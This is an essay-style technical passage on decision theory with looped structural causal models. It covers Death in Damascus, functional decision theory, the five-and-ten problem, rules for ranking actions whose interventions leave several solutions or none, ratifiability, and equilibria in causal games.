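Removing the arrow from action to prediction can still leave a loop between the agent's decision and its beliefs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a man in Damascus whom Death has promised to come for tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, a perfect predictor, will be wherever he goes. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed when comparing the options. If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so he decides to flee. Once he notices this, he expects Death in Aleppo, so he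 decides to stay.

Let A be his decision and B the decision he expects to make, with 0 for staying and 1 for fleeing. Then A = 1−B and B = A, which is the unsolvable loop again. Intervening on A doesn't remove this loop, because he intervenes within each evaluation, and the loop connects the result of one evaluation to the beliefs he brings to the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways out. The man can go on believing that he is staying even as he rides to Aleppo, keep revising his beliefs until Death arrives, or give up after some number of rounds. He can also randomize in a way that Death can predict but he can't. In their version, where fleeing has a small cost, he settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, at which both options look equally good to him. Allowing probabilities gives a solution, much as including 0 in the range did for Halpern's loop X = Y, Y = −X. But at that probability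 his rule doesn't select a single action, so A no longer has an ordinary structural equation.

### When the loop runs beside the action

Suppose an agent decides whether to sign a contract (A = 1), and two forecasters, P and Q, announce whether it will renew the contract next year. The agent signs if the first forecaster predicts renewal. The first forecaster always repeats the second one's forecast. The second repeats the first one's if the agent doesn't sign, and contradicts it if the agent does:

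- A = P
- P = Q
- Q = P if A = 0, and Q = 1−P if A = 1

The forecasters are related much like the lamp's two switches. Without an intervention, the only solution is (A, P, Q) = (0, 0, 0).

When the agent evaluates its options, the loop between the forecasters remains. After do(A=1), they contradict each other and there is no solution, so every claim is vacuously true under the all-solutions rule. After do(A=0), they copy each other and there are two solutions, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the forecasts are not determined.

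The same problem arises for the option that the agent actually takes. The agent doesn't sign, and both forecasters predict no renewal. Yet the counterfactual "if the agent didn't sign, both forecasters would predict no renewal" is false under the all-solutions rule. Composition, which Sjölander's framework guarantees, fails here as it did for the lamp.

Copies of an agent can produce the same problem, depending on how we write the equations. MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could model two identical agents as causing each other's policies, though they don't do so themselves. With two agents, this loop passes through the action node. With three, A, T₁ and T₂, it may not:

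| Equations | Solutions (A, T₁, T₂) without an intervention | After do(A=1) |
|---|---|---|
| A = T₁, T₁ = T₂, T₂ = A | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| A = T₁, T₁ = T₂, T₂ = T₁ | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |

Without an intervention, the three choices match in every solution of either model. After do(A=1), only the first model guarantees that they match. In the second, T₁ and T₂ form a loop of their own, so the agent can't infer from its own choice what they would do. The three agents' choices match because they run the same program, not because any agent copies another, so nothing about the agents gives a reason to prefer one set of equations over the other.

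### Setting the act or setting the function

We can represent this directly by adding a variable F for the program's output, with the equations A = F, T₁ = F and T₂ = F. Yudkowsky and Soares build *functional decision theory* on this idea. An agent that follows the theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. They compare the agent and its copies to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither causes the other to do so. A coincidental match doesn't count. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. A good predictor has an accurate representation of the agent's function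 F, so her prediction also depends on F.

Causal decision theory evaluates an option with the intervention do(A=a), which changes the physical act and leaves the copies and the prediction as they were. Functional decision theory uses do(F=a), which changes the act, the copies and the prediction together.

The choice between the two also affects which loops remain. Suppose the function responds to the prediction, and the equations for the act and the prediction are A = F and P = F:

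| Intervention | Solutions (F, A, P) if F = 1−P | Solutions (F, A, P) if F = P |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
| do(A=0) | None | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) |
| do(A=1) | None | (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
| do(F=0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| do(F=1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The loop runs between F and P, so setting the physical act doesn't break it. Setting the function's output breaks the loop and leaves one solution for each option. Yudkowsky and Soares draw their graphs without loops, but the table follows from the definition of an intervention.

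A model can avoid the loop even when the agent sees the prediction, by using a separate function output for each thing the agent might see. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would take only that box *on seeing it full*. Let 1 stand for taking only the second box, and let F₁ and F₀ be the outputs for seeing it full and seeing it empty. Then the prediction P equals F₁, and the action A equals F₁ if the box is full and F₀ if it is empty. Neither output depends on P, so each pair of outputs gives exactly one solution. For example, an agent with F₁ = 0 and F₀ = 1 finds the second box empty and takes only that box.

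An agent that sees a full box evaluates taking both boxes by do(F₁=0), and in the resulting solution the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this odd consequence.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the difference between the two theories partly to what it means to intervene on a policy. Intervening could mean changing the physical result of compiling one agent's source code, or changing how that code compiles everywhere. An agent that learns from experiments can easily confuse the two. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that sometimes acts at random to learn what its options lead to. It applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing might turn out well as a random experiment, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't hold a single anomaly against the agent, but an agent with a regular policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.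 Random experiments show the effects of do(A=a), and the agent would be wrong to use them to estimate the effects of do(F=a).

If the function in fact outputs 0, then "the function outputs 1" is logically impossible, so functional decision theory requires evaluating counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of them. Ideally, an operator called "true" would take any logical sentence and return a description of how the world would look if it held, but they don't know how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has a graph of everything that depends on F. They don't know how to construct such a graph, or whether Pearl's framework is adequate for it, and describe learning these dependencies from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study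 of their theory.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the same difficulty for *updateless decision theory*, a related theory that also sets the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent would have to recognize its algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. Algorithms that differ from the agent's are harder still to handle. If an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, we can write T = F ⊕ x, where x is an exogenous variable that equals 1 in 20% of cases, and do(F=a) then leaves one solution in every context. But it's unclear what equation to write for an opponent who relies on a rough model of the agent, or for an algorithm that merely tends to agree with it. A function node makes the equations easy to solve only because the modeller has already decided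 which variables depend on it.

### When the program's output stays fixed

Suppose that the agent's program outputs 0, so that F = 0, and the agent considers A = 1. If A = F is an ordinary structural equation, do(A=1) replaces it and leaves one solution, with F = 0 and A = 1. That solution describes an agent whose hardware failed to carry out its program's output.

The agent could instead treat A = F as a constraint of the kind that Beckers and colleagues add to causal models, which an intervention doesn't remove. Then A = 1, F = 0 and A = F must all hold. There is no solution, so every claim about what would follow from choosing 1 is vacuously true.

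Which of the two is right depends on what A stands for. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) gives examples of variables that depend on others by definition, such as whether a player has won two rounds out of three. Nobody can change whether the player has done so without changing the result of some round. If A means "what the program outputs", then A = F is also true by definition, and keeping it as a constraint makes sense. If A is the movement of a robot's arm, A = F describes a mechanism that can break.

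But an agent considering an alternative action should rarely assume a broken mechanism. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that such damage would have other bad consequences. If it always goes left for this reason, its reasoning is faulty.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to causal decision theory on similar grounds. They argue that changing the act while holding the decision function fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. There is no solution if the calculator has to be working. But a causal decision theorist removes the equation that connects the display to the sum, which leaves a consistent description of a broken calculator. The better objection is that a broken calculator is no guide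 to what working ones would display, which is what an agent with copies or predictors needs to know.

We can keep the constraint and still get a solution if we remove the equation F = 0 before setting A to 1. The constraint then makes F equal 1, and the copies and the prediction follow, so the result is the same as after do(F=1). Beckers and colleagues similarly disconnected the Celsius temperature from its equation so that they could set the Fahrenheit one.

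### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that reason about their own source code can fail in a way that looks similar. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

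Given enough time to search, this agent takes the 5. The explanation uses *Löb's theorem*, by which a statement is provable if one can prove that it is true whenever it is provable. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true because the universe pays 5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in ordinary logic an "if … then" statement with a false "if" clause is true.
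3. So a proof of S would make S true. The agent can prove this, and by Löb's theorem S therefore has a proof.
4. The agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

Soares and Fallenstein give a simpler example with a procedure that searches for proofs to identify an agent's best option. The options High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent's program always outputs Low. The procedure first searches for an option that provably leads to the best outcome. Because the agent provably never chooses Med, the statement "if it chooses Med, the outcome is 3" is provable. If the procedure checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the best option.

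Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* explains why the same procedure is safe when an agent uses it to evaluate itself. If the agent could prove that it doesn't choose Med, it could also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. It would then choose Med, which is a contradiction, unless it had already found another option with that outcome. Demski and Garrabrant's agent lacks this protection because its spurious proof gives the $10 bill a low value, so the agent doesn't take the bill and the mistake stays hidden. If the proof had given the bill a high value, the agent would have taken it and exposed the mistake.

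In Halpern's semantics, a counterfactual is vacuously true when its intervention leaves no solution, not merely when its "if" clause is false. Let U be the money the agent receives. If the agent takes the 5, the equations are A = 5 and U = A, and the only solution is A = 5 and U = 5. The logical conditional "A = 10 ⇒ U = 0" holds in that solution because A isn't 10. But the counterfactual [A←10](U = 0) is false, because the intervention replaces A = 5 with A = 10, and the only solution is then A = 10 and U = 10.

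| What an agent that takes the 5 uses to evaluate the 10 | "I would get 10" | "I would get 0" |
|---|---|---|
| A logical conditional | True | True |
| Probability conditional on taking the 10 | Undefined | Undefined |
| do(A=10), replacing A = 5 | True | False |
| do(A=10), keeping A = 5 as a constraint | Vacuously true | Vacuously true |

The second row is undefined because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that is certain it won't take the 10 has to divide by zero. In the last row, the agent keeps a fact about its own behaviour that the intervention should have removed, so the causal model gives the same useless answers as the logical conditional. The agent can detect this, though, by checking whether ⟨A←10⟩true holds.

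A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the five-and-ten problem on using a logical "if" instead of a counterfactual one, and expects that other formalisms could avoid it fairly easily. The third row supports this, but the intervention gives the right answer there because someone has already identified the action node and supplied the equation U = A. Demski and Garrabrant argue that dividing the world into an agent and everything else is most of the task, and that an agent inside the world can't simply observe how its surroundings depend on its action. Soares and Fallenstein add that an accurate description of a machine would contain transistors and no single variable for its choice.

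The difficulty also arises for agents that don't search for proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* constructs a five-and-ten problem for an agent that uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The obstacle is that nobody can observe the results of actions the agent doesn't take. An agent that tried to learn its structural equations from experience would have the same trouble. If it has always taken the 5, its records fit U = A no better than an equation in which taking the 10 pays nothing.

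## Ranking actions by their solution sets

When an agent evaluates an option by intervening on its action node, loops that don't pass through that node can leave several solutions or none. The agent then has a set of possible outcomes for each option and needs a rule for comparing the sets.

Suppose an investor with a stake in a business venture has three actions, A = 0, 1 or 2. Two partners decide whether to join the venture. B equals 1 if the first partner joins, and C equals 1 if the second does. The investor's payoff, U, can be 0, 1, 5 or 10.

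| Action | Equations for B and C | Payoff U | Solutions (B, C, U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | B = 0, C = 0 | 5 | (0, 0, 5) |
| A = 1 | B = C, C = B | 10 if B = 1, otherwise 0 | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 10) |
| A = 2 | B = C, C = 1−B | 1 | None |

If the investor sells the stake (A = 0), the venture ends and the investor gets 5. If the investor offers equal terms (A = 1), each partner does whatever the other does, and the investor gets 10 only if they join. If the investor offers different terms (A = 2), the investor gets a fixed fee of 1. The first partner still copies the second, but the second now wants to do the opposite of the first.

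### Three rules and three choices

A cautious investor might rank actions by the payoff they guarantee. Under Halpern's definition of the all-solutions counterfactual, this is the largest v for which [A←a](U ≥ v) is true. A = 0 guarantees 5 and A = 1 guarantees 0. A = 2 has no solutions, so "U is at least 10" is vacuously true and A = 2 ranks first, although its payoff equation gives 1. "U is 0" is also vacuously true under A = 2, but this doesn't lower its rank because the ranking depends only on the highest guarantee.

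Requiring a solution to exist changes the choice to A = 0, because A = 2 then doesn't guarantee any payoff, not even 0. An optimistic investor would rank actions by their best payoff in any solution and choose A = 1. An investor who assigns probability p to the solution with B = 1 would expect a payoff of 10p from A = 1, which is more than 5 if p exceeds 1/2.

| Rule | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 | Choice |
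|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff guaranteed in all solutions | 5 | 0 | 10 | A = 2 |
| The same, if a solution exists | 5 | 0 | Nothing | A = 0 |
| Highest payoff in some solution | 5 | 10 | Nothing | A = 1 |
| Expected payoff | 5 | 10p | Undefined | A = 1 if p > 1/2, A = 0 if p < 1/2 |

### Why an empty set looks best to a cautious agent

An action's guaranteed payoff is the minimum payoff over its solutions. Adding a solution to a set can't raise the minimum, so the empty set's minimum must be at least as high as that of any other set, which makes it the top value in the range. Similarly, the empty set's maximum is the bottom value, because adding a solution can't lower the maximum.

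Some programming languages follow this convention. In JavaScript, the minimum of no numbers is infinity and the maximum is minus infinity. Python raises an error in both cases, which is safer for an agent that ranks its options automatically.

The danger comes from asking what holds in every solution, whichever arithmetic operation the agent uses. An agent that minimizes its largest possible loss uses a maximum, and the empty set again ranks best because it has the smallest maximum. A safety rule that forbids an action if disaster *might* follow has the same flaw. It uses the some-solution counterfactual, so it permits an action that leaves no solution, because there is no solution in which disaster occurs.

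If there are several contexts, the agent has to check that an action has a solution in every context to which it gives some probability, not just in one. Suppose that a coin toss decides how the second partner responds to A = 2. If it lands heads, neither partner joins and the investor gets the fee of 1. If it lands tails, there is no solution, as before. The guarantee is 1 in the first context and vacuously 10 in the second, which averages 5.5. A = 2 again beats the 5 from A = 0, although it pays no more than 1 in any solution.

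### Caution, optimism, probabilities and exclusion

Once we require solutions to exist, comparing guarantees gives a result that doesn't depend on how the system reaches a solution. The investor who sells gets 5 even if a rival can persuade the partners to choose the worse solution. The drawback is that the rule judges each action only by its worst solution. If A = 1 paid a million when the partners joined and 4 when they didn't, the rule would still choose the certain 5.

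Optimism makes sense when the agent can influence which solution occurs. If the investor can persuade the first partner to join, the investor should evaluate the combined intervention do(A=1, B=1), which has only one solution, paying 10. Doing so leads to the same choice without optimism. An optimistic investor with no such influence would choose A = 1 even if the partners almost never joined, simply because a solution in which they join exists.

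Assigning probabilities to the solutions takes both into account. The equations don't supply p, but the investor may not need an exact value. If p is between 0.6 and 0.9, A = 1 has a higher expected payoff than A = 0 throughout the range. If p is between 0.3 and 0.8, the better action depends on p, and an investor who wants the highest guaranteed expected payoff should sell, because the expected payoff of A = 1 could be as low as 3. With no information about p, the range is 0 to 1, and choosing the highest guaranteed expected payoff gives the same answer as the cautious rule.

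The remaining approach is to exclude any action without a solution before comparing the others. This prevents the mistake about A = 2, but it can discard a good option. The fee for A = 2 doesn't depend on B or C. If the fee were 7 instead of 1, an investor who solved only the equations that affect the payoff would choose A = 2 and get 7. Under exclusion, the investor would sell for 5 because of a conflict between the partners that doesn't affect the payoff. And if no action has a solution, exclusion leaves no actions to choose from.

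I would therefore treat an unsolvable action as a reason to re-examine the model. The agent can ignore the conflict if the payoff doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, the agent needs to know what would happen when the equations can't all hold, and until it does, it has no basis for giving the action a high or low value.

### When forcing the act makes it look worse

The lamp model shows a different problem, which can arise even when the chosen action has solutions. Suppose W is now an agent's act, with W = 1 if the agent lights the lamp. The agent gets 10 if switch Y is up and 0 if it is down. The rod and the motor work as before, but the equation W = Y AND Z now means that the agent lights the lamp exactly when both switches are up. The only solution is still (1, 1, 1), so an agent that follows this equation gets 10.

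If the agent evaluates lighting the lamp with do(W=1), there are two solutions. The payoff is 10 in (1, 1, 1) and 0 in (1, 0, 0), so the intervention guarantees only 0. A cautious agent would accept 5 to give up control of the lamp, although it would get 10 by carrying on as it is.

This agent would never light the lamp when both switches are down, as in (1, 0, 0). The intervention removes the agent's equation, so it shows what would happen if something outside the agent forced the lamp to stay lit.

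Structural causal models represent actions as interventions. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) examines what could justify this. It starts from *decision models*, which only map each action to a probability distribution over outcomes, and looks for assumptions, mainly about symmetry, under which equating actions with interventions is correct. In the lamp example, the agent's act and the corresponding intervention allow different outcomes, which is a reason to want such a justification.

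### Checking the choice against the original model

After ranking its options, an agent can check whether its chosen act and expected payoff occur together in some solution of the model without an intervention. In symbols, this condition is ⟨ ⟩(A = a and U = v), where the empty brackets mean that no equation has changed.

We can check whether a solution after do(A=a) also satisfies the original model by putting the values of the other variables into the agent's own equation. If the equation returns a, the solution satisfies the original model, because the intervention changed no other equation. If it returns something else, the solution exists only because of the intervention.

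For the lamp, the cautious evaluation of W = 1 relied on (1, 0, 0). The agent's equation there gives 0 AND 0 = 0, not 1, so the expected payoff of 0 fails the check. In (1, 1, 1) the equation gives 1, so a payoff of 10 passes. The vacuous guarantee of 10 for W = 0 also fails because no solution has W = 0.

The check depends on whether the equation describes how the agent will decide. Suppose the agent reads the ranking and commits to lighting the lamp however the switches are set. Its equation is then W = 1, both solutions satisfy the new model, and the guarantee of 0 is accurate. An agent that chooses by ranking its acts doesn't follow the equation W = Y AND Z, so a model that contains both the ranking and that equation is wrong about the agent.

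For the same reason, the check is weaker in the investor example. If the investor always takes the top-ranked action a, the equation for A is the constant A = a. The model without an intervention is then the same as the model after do(A=a), so the check only tests whether a solution exists. It rejects A = 2 and accepts both A = 0 and A = 1.

The agent should also apply the check only after it has compared its options. Suppose the investor's equation is A = 0. No solution of the original model has A = 1, so an investor who applied the check first would reject A = 1 without looking at its payoff. Selling would then pass the check even if it paid nothing. This resembles the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes the smaller bill because of a fact about its own behaviour.

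### Comparing responses instead of acts

An agent that can respond to other variables can choose its equation and not just its act. Suppose the investor can make the choice of terms depend on whether the first partner joins. Each row below replaces the equation for A with a different rule:

| Rule for A | Solutions (A, B, C) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Always 1 | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | 0 and 10 |
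| Always 2 | None | None |
| 1 if B = 1, otherwise 0 | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | 5 and 10 |
| 1 if B = 1, otherwise 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 10 |

The fourth rule guarantees as much as selling and might pay 10. It avoids the payoff of 0 because an investor who follows it never offers equal terms to partners who stay out. An investor could not find this option by comparing only fixed acts.

The last rule seems even better because it uses the unsolvable action to rule out the bad case, which leaves a single solution that pays 10. If B were 0, the investor would choose A = 2, and the equations for B and C would then conflict, so no solution has B = 0. The lamp agent gets its 10 in the same way, because it leaves the lamp dark whenever a switch is down, and a dark lamp has no solution.

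Whether this works depends on what the conflict does. If the variables update one at a time in random order and the venture survives, the partners keep changing their minds under A = 2. Eventually B becomes 1, the investor switches to equal terms, and everyone settles at (1, 1, 1). In that case the guarantee is correct. If the conflict instead ends the venture, the investor has relied on an outcome that the equations leave out. Checking that the rule as a whole has a solution doesn't reveal this problem, because it does have one. The agent also has to check each act that its rule could require.

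### Ratifiable choices

Causal decision theorists use a related test called *ratifiability*, which Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983. An option is ratifiable if an agent that had decided on it would still consider it at least as good as the alternatives. To apply the test, the agent supposes that it has chosen the option, updates its beliefs about predictions and anything else its decision gives evidence about, and then compares all its options using those beliefs.

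Unless he can randomize, the man whom Death has promised to meet has no ratifiable option, because deciding on either city makes him prefer the other. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option, because an agent that has decided to take one box expects it to be full, and causal decision theory then recommends taking the other box too.

Ratifiability asks for more than the consistency check does. The check asks only whether the act and its payoff can occur together. An investor who always sells passes it, whatever the other actions would pay. To ratify selling, the investor has to compare it with A = 1 and A = 2, which again requires a rule for sets of solutions:

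- If unsolvable actions count as guaranteeing 10, selling isn't ratifiable.
- If the investor compares guarantees and requires solutions to exist, selling is ratifiable.
- If the investor is optimistic, only A = 1 is ratifiable.

So ratifiability can't replace the choice of a rule. It deals with the evidence an agent's decision provides about other things, but it doesn't help to value an alternative that has two solutions or none.

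### Equilibrium in causal games

A Nash equilibrium in game theory meets a similar condition, because every player's strategy is a best response to the others and so each player would ratify their own choice. Hammond and colleagues combine this idea with causal models by adding a variable for each *decision rule*, which specifies how a player acts given what they observe. A *rationality relation* lists the rules a player might adopt in response to the other players' rules and the details of the game. A *rational outcome* satisfies all these relations at once. Hammond and colleagues compare rational outcomes to the solutions of looped causal models, because a game can have many rational outcomes or none.

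In their main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system sees only the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

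| Equilibrium | Worker's average payoff | If something forces the worker to go | If something prevents the worker from going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers go, and no lazy ones | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Everybody goes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 to 3 |

The interventions on the act in the last two columns are hidden from the hiring system, so its decision rule stays the same. Some entries are ranges because an equilibrium doesn't always determine how the system would treat applicants who don't appear in it. For example, if nobody goes to university, a rule that rejects every graduate doesn't lower the firm's payoff.

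Across all the equilibria, going to university yields a payoff between −1.5 and 3.5, and not going yields between 0 and 5. A cautious adviser, who compares the worst payoffs, and an optimistic one, who compares the best, would therefore both recommend not going. But if everybody else goes, going is better, because it yields 3.5 and not going yields at most 3. Both advisers miss this because the payoffs they compare may come from different equilibria. Hammond and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the options within each equilibrium, but here neither option is better in all of them. The investor can't make this comparison, because the two solutions under A = 1 don't correspond to two different states under A = 0.

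An intervention on the decision rule gives different results, because the other players know about it and can adapt. If the worker's rule is "always go", the hiring system accepts graduates and the worker gets exactly 3.5. If a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of type, the firm learns nothing about a worker's type from education. The system then hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 4.25.

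The lottery rule fails the consistency check because no equilibrium of the original game contains it. Workers whom the firm would hire anyway would rather not pay for university. The lottery's payoff of 4.25 is still a sensible answer, because someone outside the game imposes the lottery. The check is useful for an agent's own choices, but a government shouldn't use it to dismiss a policy that workers would never have adopted themselves.

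Hammond and colleagues also apply their framework to the British home insurance market, where a regulator proposed banning insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In their simplified model with two insurers, the share of customers who switch is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban, depending on the equilibrium, and 0% or 43.2% after it. When they give the equilibria equal probability, average switching falls from 36% to 21.6%, which they say confirms the regulator's prediction of less switching.

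That conclusion depends on the equal weights. Without them, the change could range from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2. The result about customers' welfare is stronger, because welfare is the same in every equilibrium of a given version of the market. The average customer's gain from buying insurance is £52 without the ban and about £23 with it. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, the gain is £72. A regulator who cares only about this number can rank the three policies without a rule for choosing among equilibria.

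Hammond and colleagues show that a game can also have no equilibria when a player forgets earlier moves or information and has to randomize separately at each decision. If a proposed rule produced a game with no equilibria, the claim that everyone would be better off in every equilibrium would be vacuously true, so a regulator would again have to check that one exists.

### What preferences over interventions assume

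Economists often infer what someone must believe from what that person prefers. Halpern and Piermont do this for interventions in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*. The actions they consider include conditional ones, such as "if growth is high, raise the interest rate". They prove that if someone's preferences among these actions satisfy five axioms, we can describe that person as maximizing expected utility, using a causal model, a probability for each context and a utility for each outcome.

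In their example, a central bank chooses between a high and a low interest rate. Inflation is high exactly when the rate is low, and employment is low only if the rate is high and growth is low. High employment is worth 2 and high inflation is worth -1. The low rate therefore yields 1 whether growth is high or low, while the high rate yields 2 if growth is high and 0 if it is low. If g is the probability of high growth, the high rate has an expected value of 2g, so the bank should choose it if g is greater than 1/2. The investor's threshold was also 1/2, but the investor's p divides probability between two solutions in the same context, whereas g is the probability of a context, and each context has one solution.

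Halpern and Piermont consider only recursive models, so every action has exactly one outcome in each context and expected utility is always defined. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, uses a different framework to derive a causal graph from preferences, and that graph also has no loops. Neither theorem specifies how an agent should value an empty solution set or one with several members.

The axioms can still show how the different rules behave when there are loops. Halpern and Piermont infer causal beliefs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between do(A=1) and do(A=1, B=0), we can treat that person as believing that B would be 0 after do(A=1). Halpern and Piermont's *Definiteness* axiom requires at least one such value for every variable after every intervention.

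For the investor, do(A=1, B=0) pays 0 and do(A=1, B=1) pays 10. A cautious investor values do(A=1) at 0 and so seems certain that the partners would stay out, while an optimistic investor seems certain that they would join. From these preferences alone, we can't tell whether the cautious investor is allowing for both solutions or firmly believes in the worse one. We can tell if we can also set C, because the preferences then imply that B and C affect each other, which violates the axiom that forbids loops.

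An investor who gives each solution some probability violates Definiteness, since 10p is neither 0 nor 10. Halpern and Piermont handle uncertainty about the correct model by adding an exogenous variable that switches between models. We could add a switch S that equals 1 with probability p, and let B = S and C = B after do(A=1). Each context then has one solution, and A = 1 still has an expected payoff of 10p. But the new model changes the effects of interventions on the second partner. Persuading the second partner to join no longer makes the first one join too, because the first partner now follows the switch.

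The lamp agent also violates *Centeredness*, the axiom that setting variables to their actual values changes nothing else. Since both switches are up and the lamp is lit, the agent should be indifferent between do(W=1) and do(W=1, Y=1). But a cautious agent values the first at 0 and the second at 10.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, discusses sequences of interventions. It notes that do(Y=y) followed by do(Z=z) changes the same equations as the reverse order, so someone who uses a causal model should have consistent preferences over such sequences. A cautious investor who evaluates one step at a time can still go wrong. Offering equal terms by itself guarantees 0, so the investor sells, even if the next step would have been to secure the first partner and get 10. The investor needs to evaluate the whole sequence as one intervention.

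Definiteness is also an argument against valuing A = 2 at 10. If we also set B, the conflict disappears because only C is left to solve for, and the payoff is 1 whether B is 0 or 1. An investor who values do(A=2) at 10 would pay up to 9 to stop anyone from setting B, although B has to be either 0 or 1. An investor who values it below 1 makes the opposite mistake and would pay to have B set to either value. The only value that satisfies the axiom is 1, the fee in the payoff equation for A = 2.
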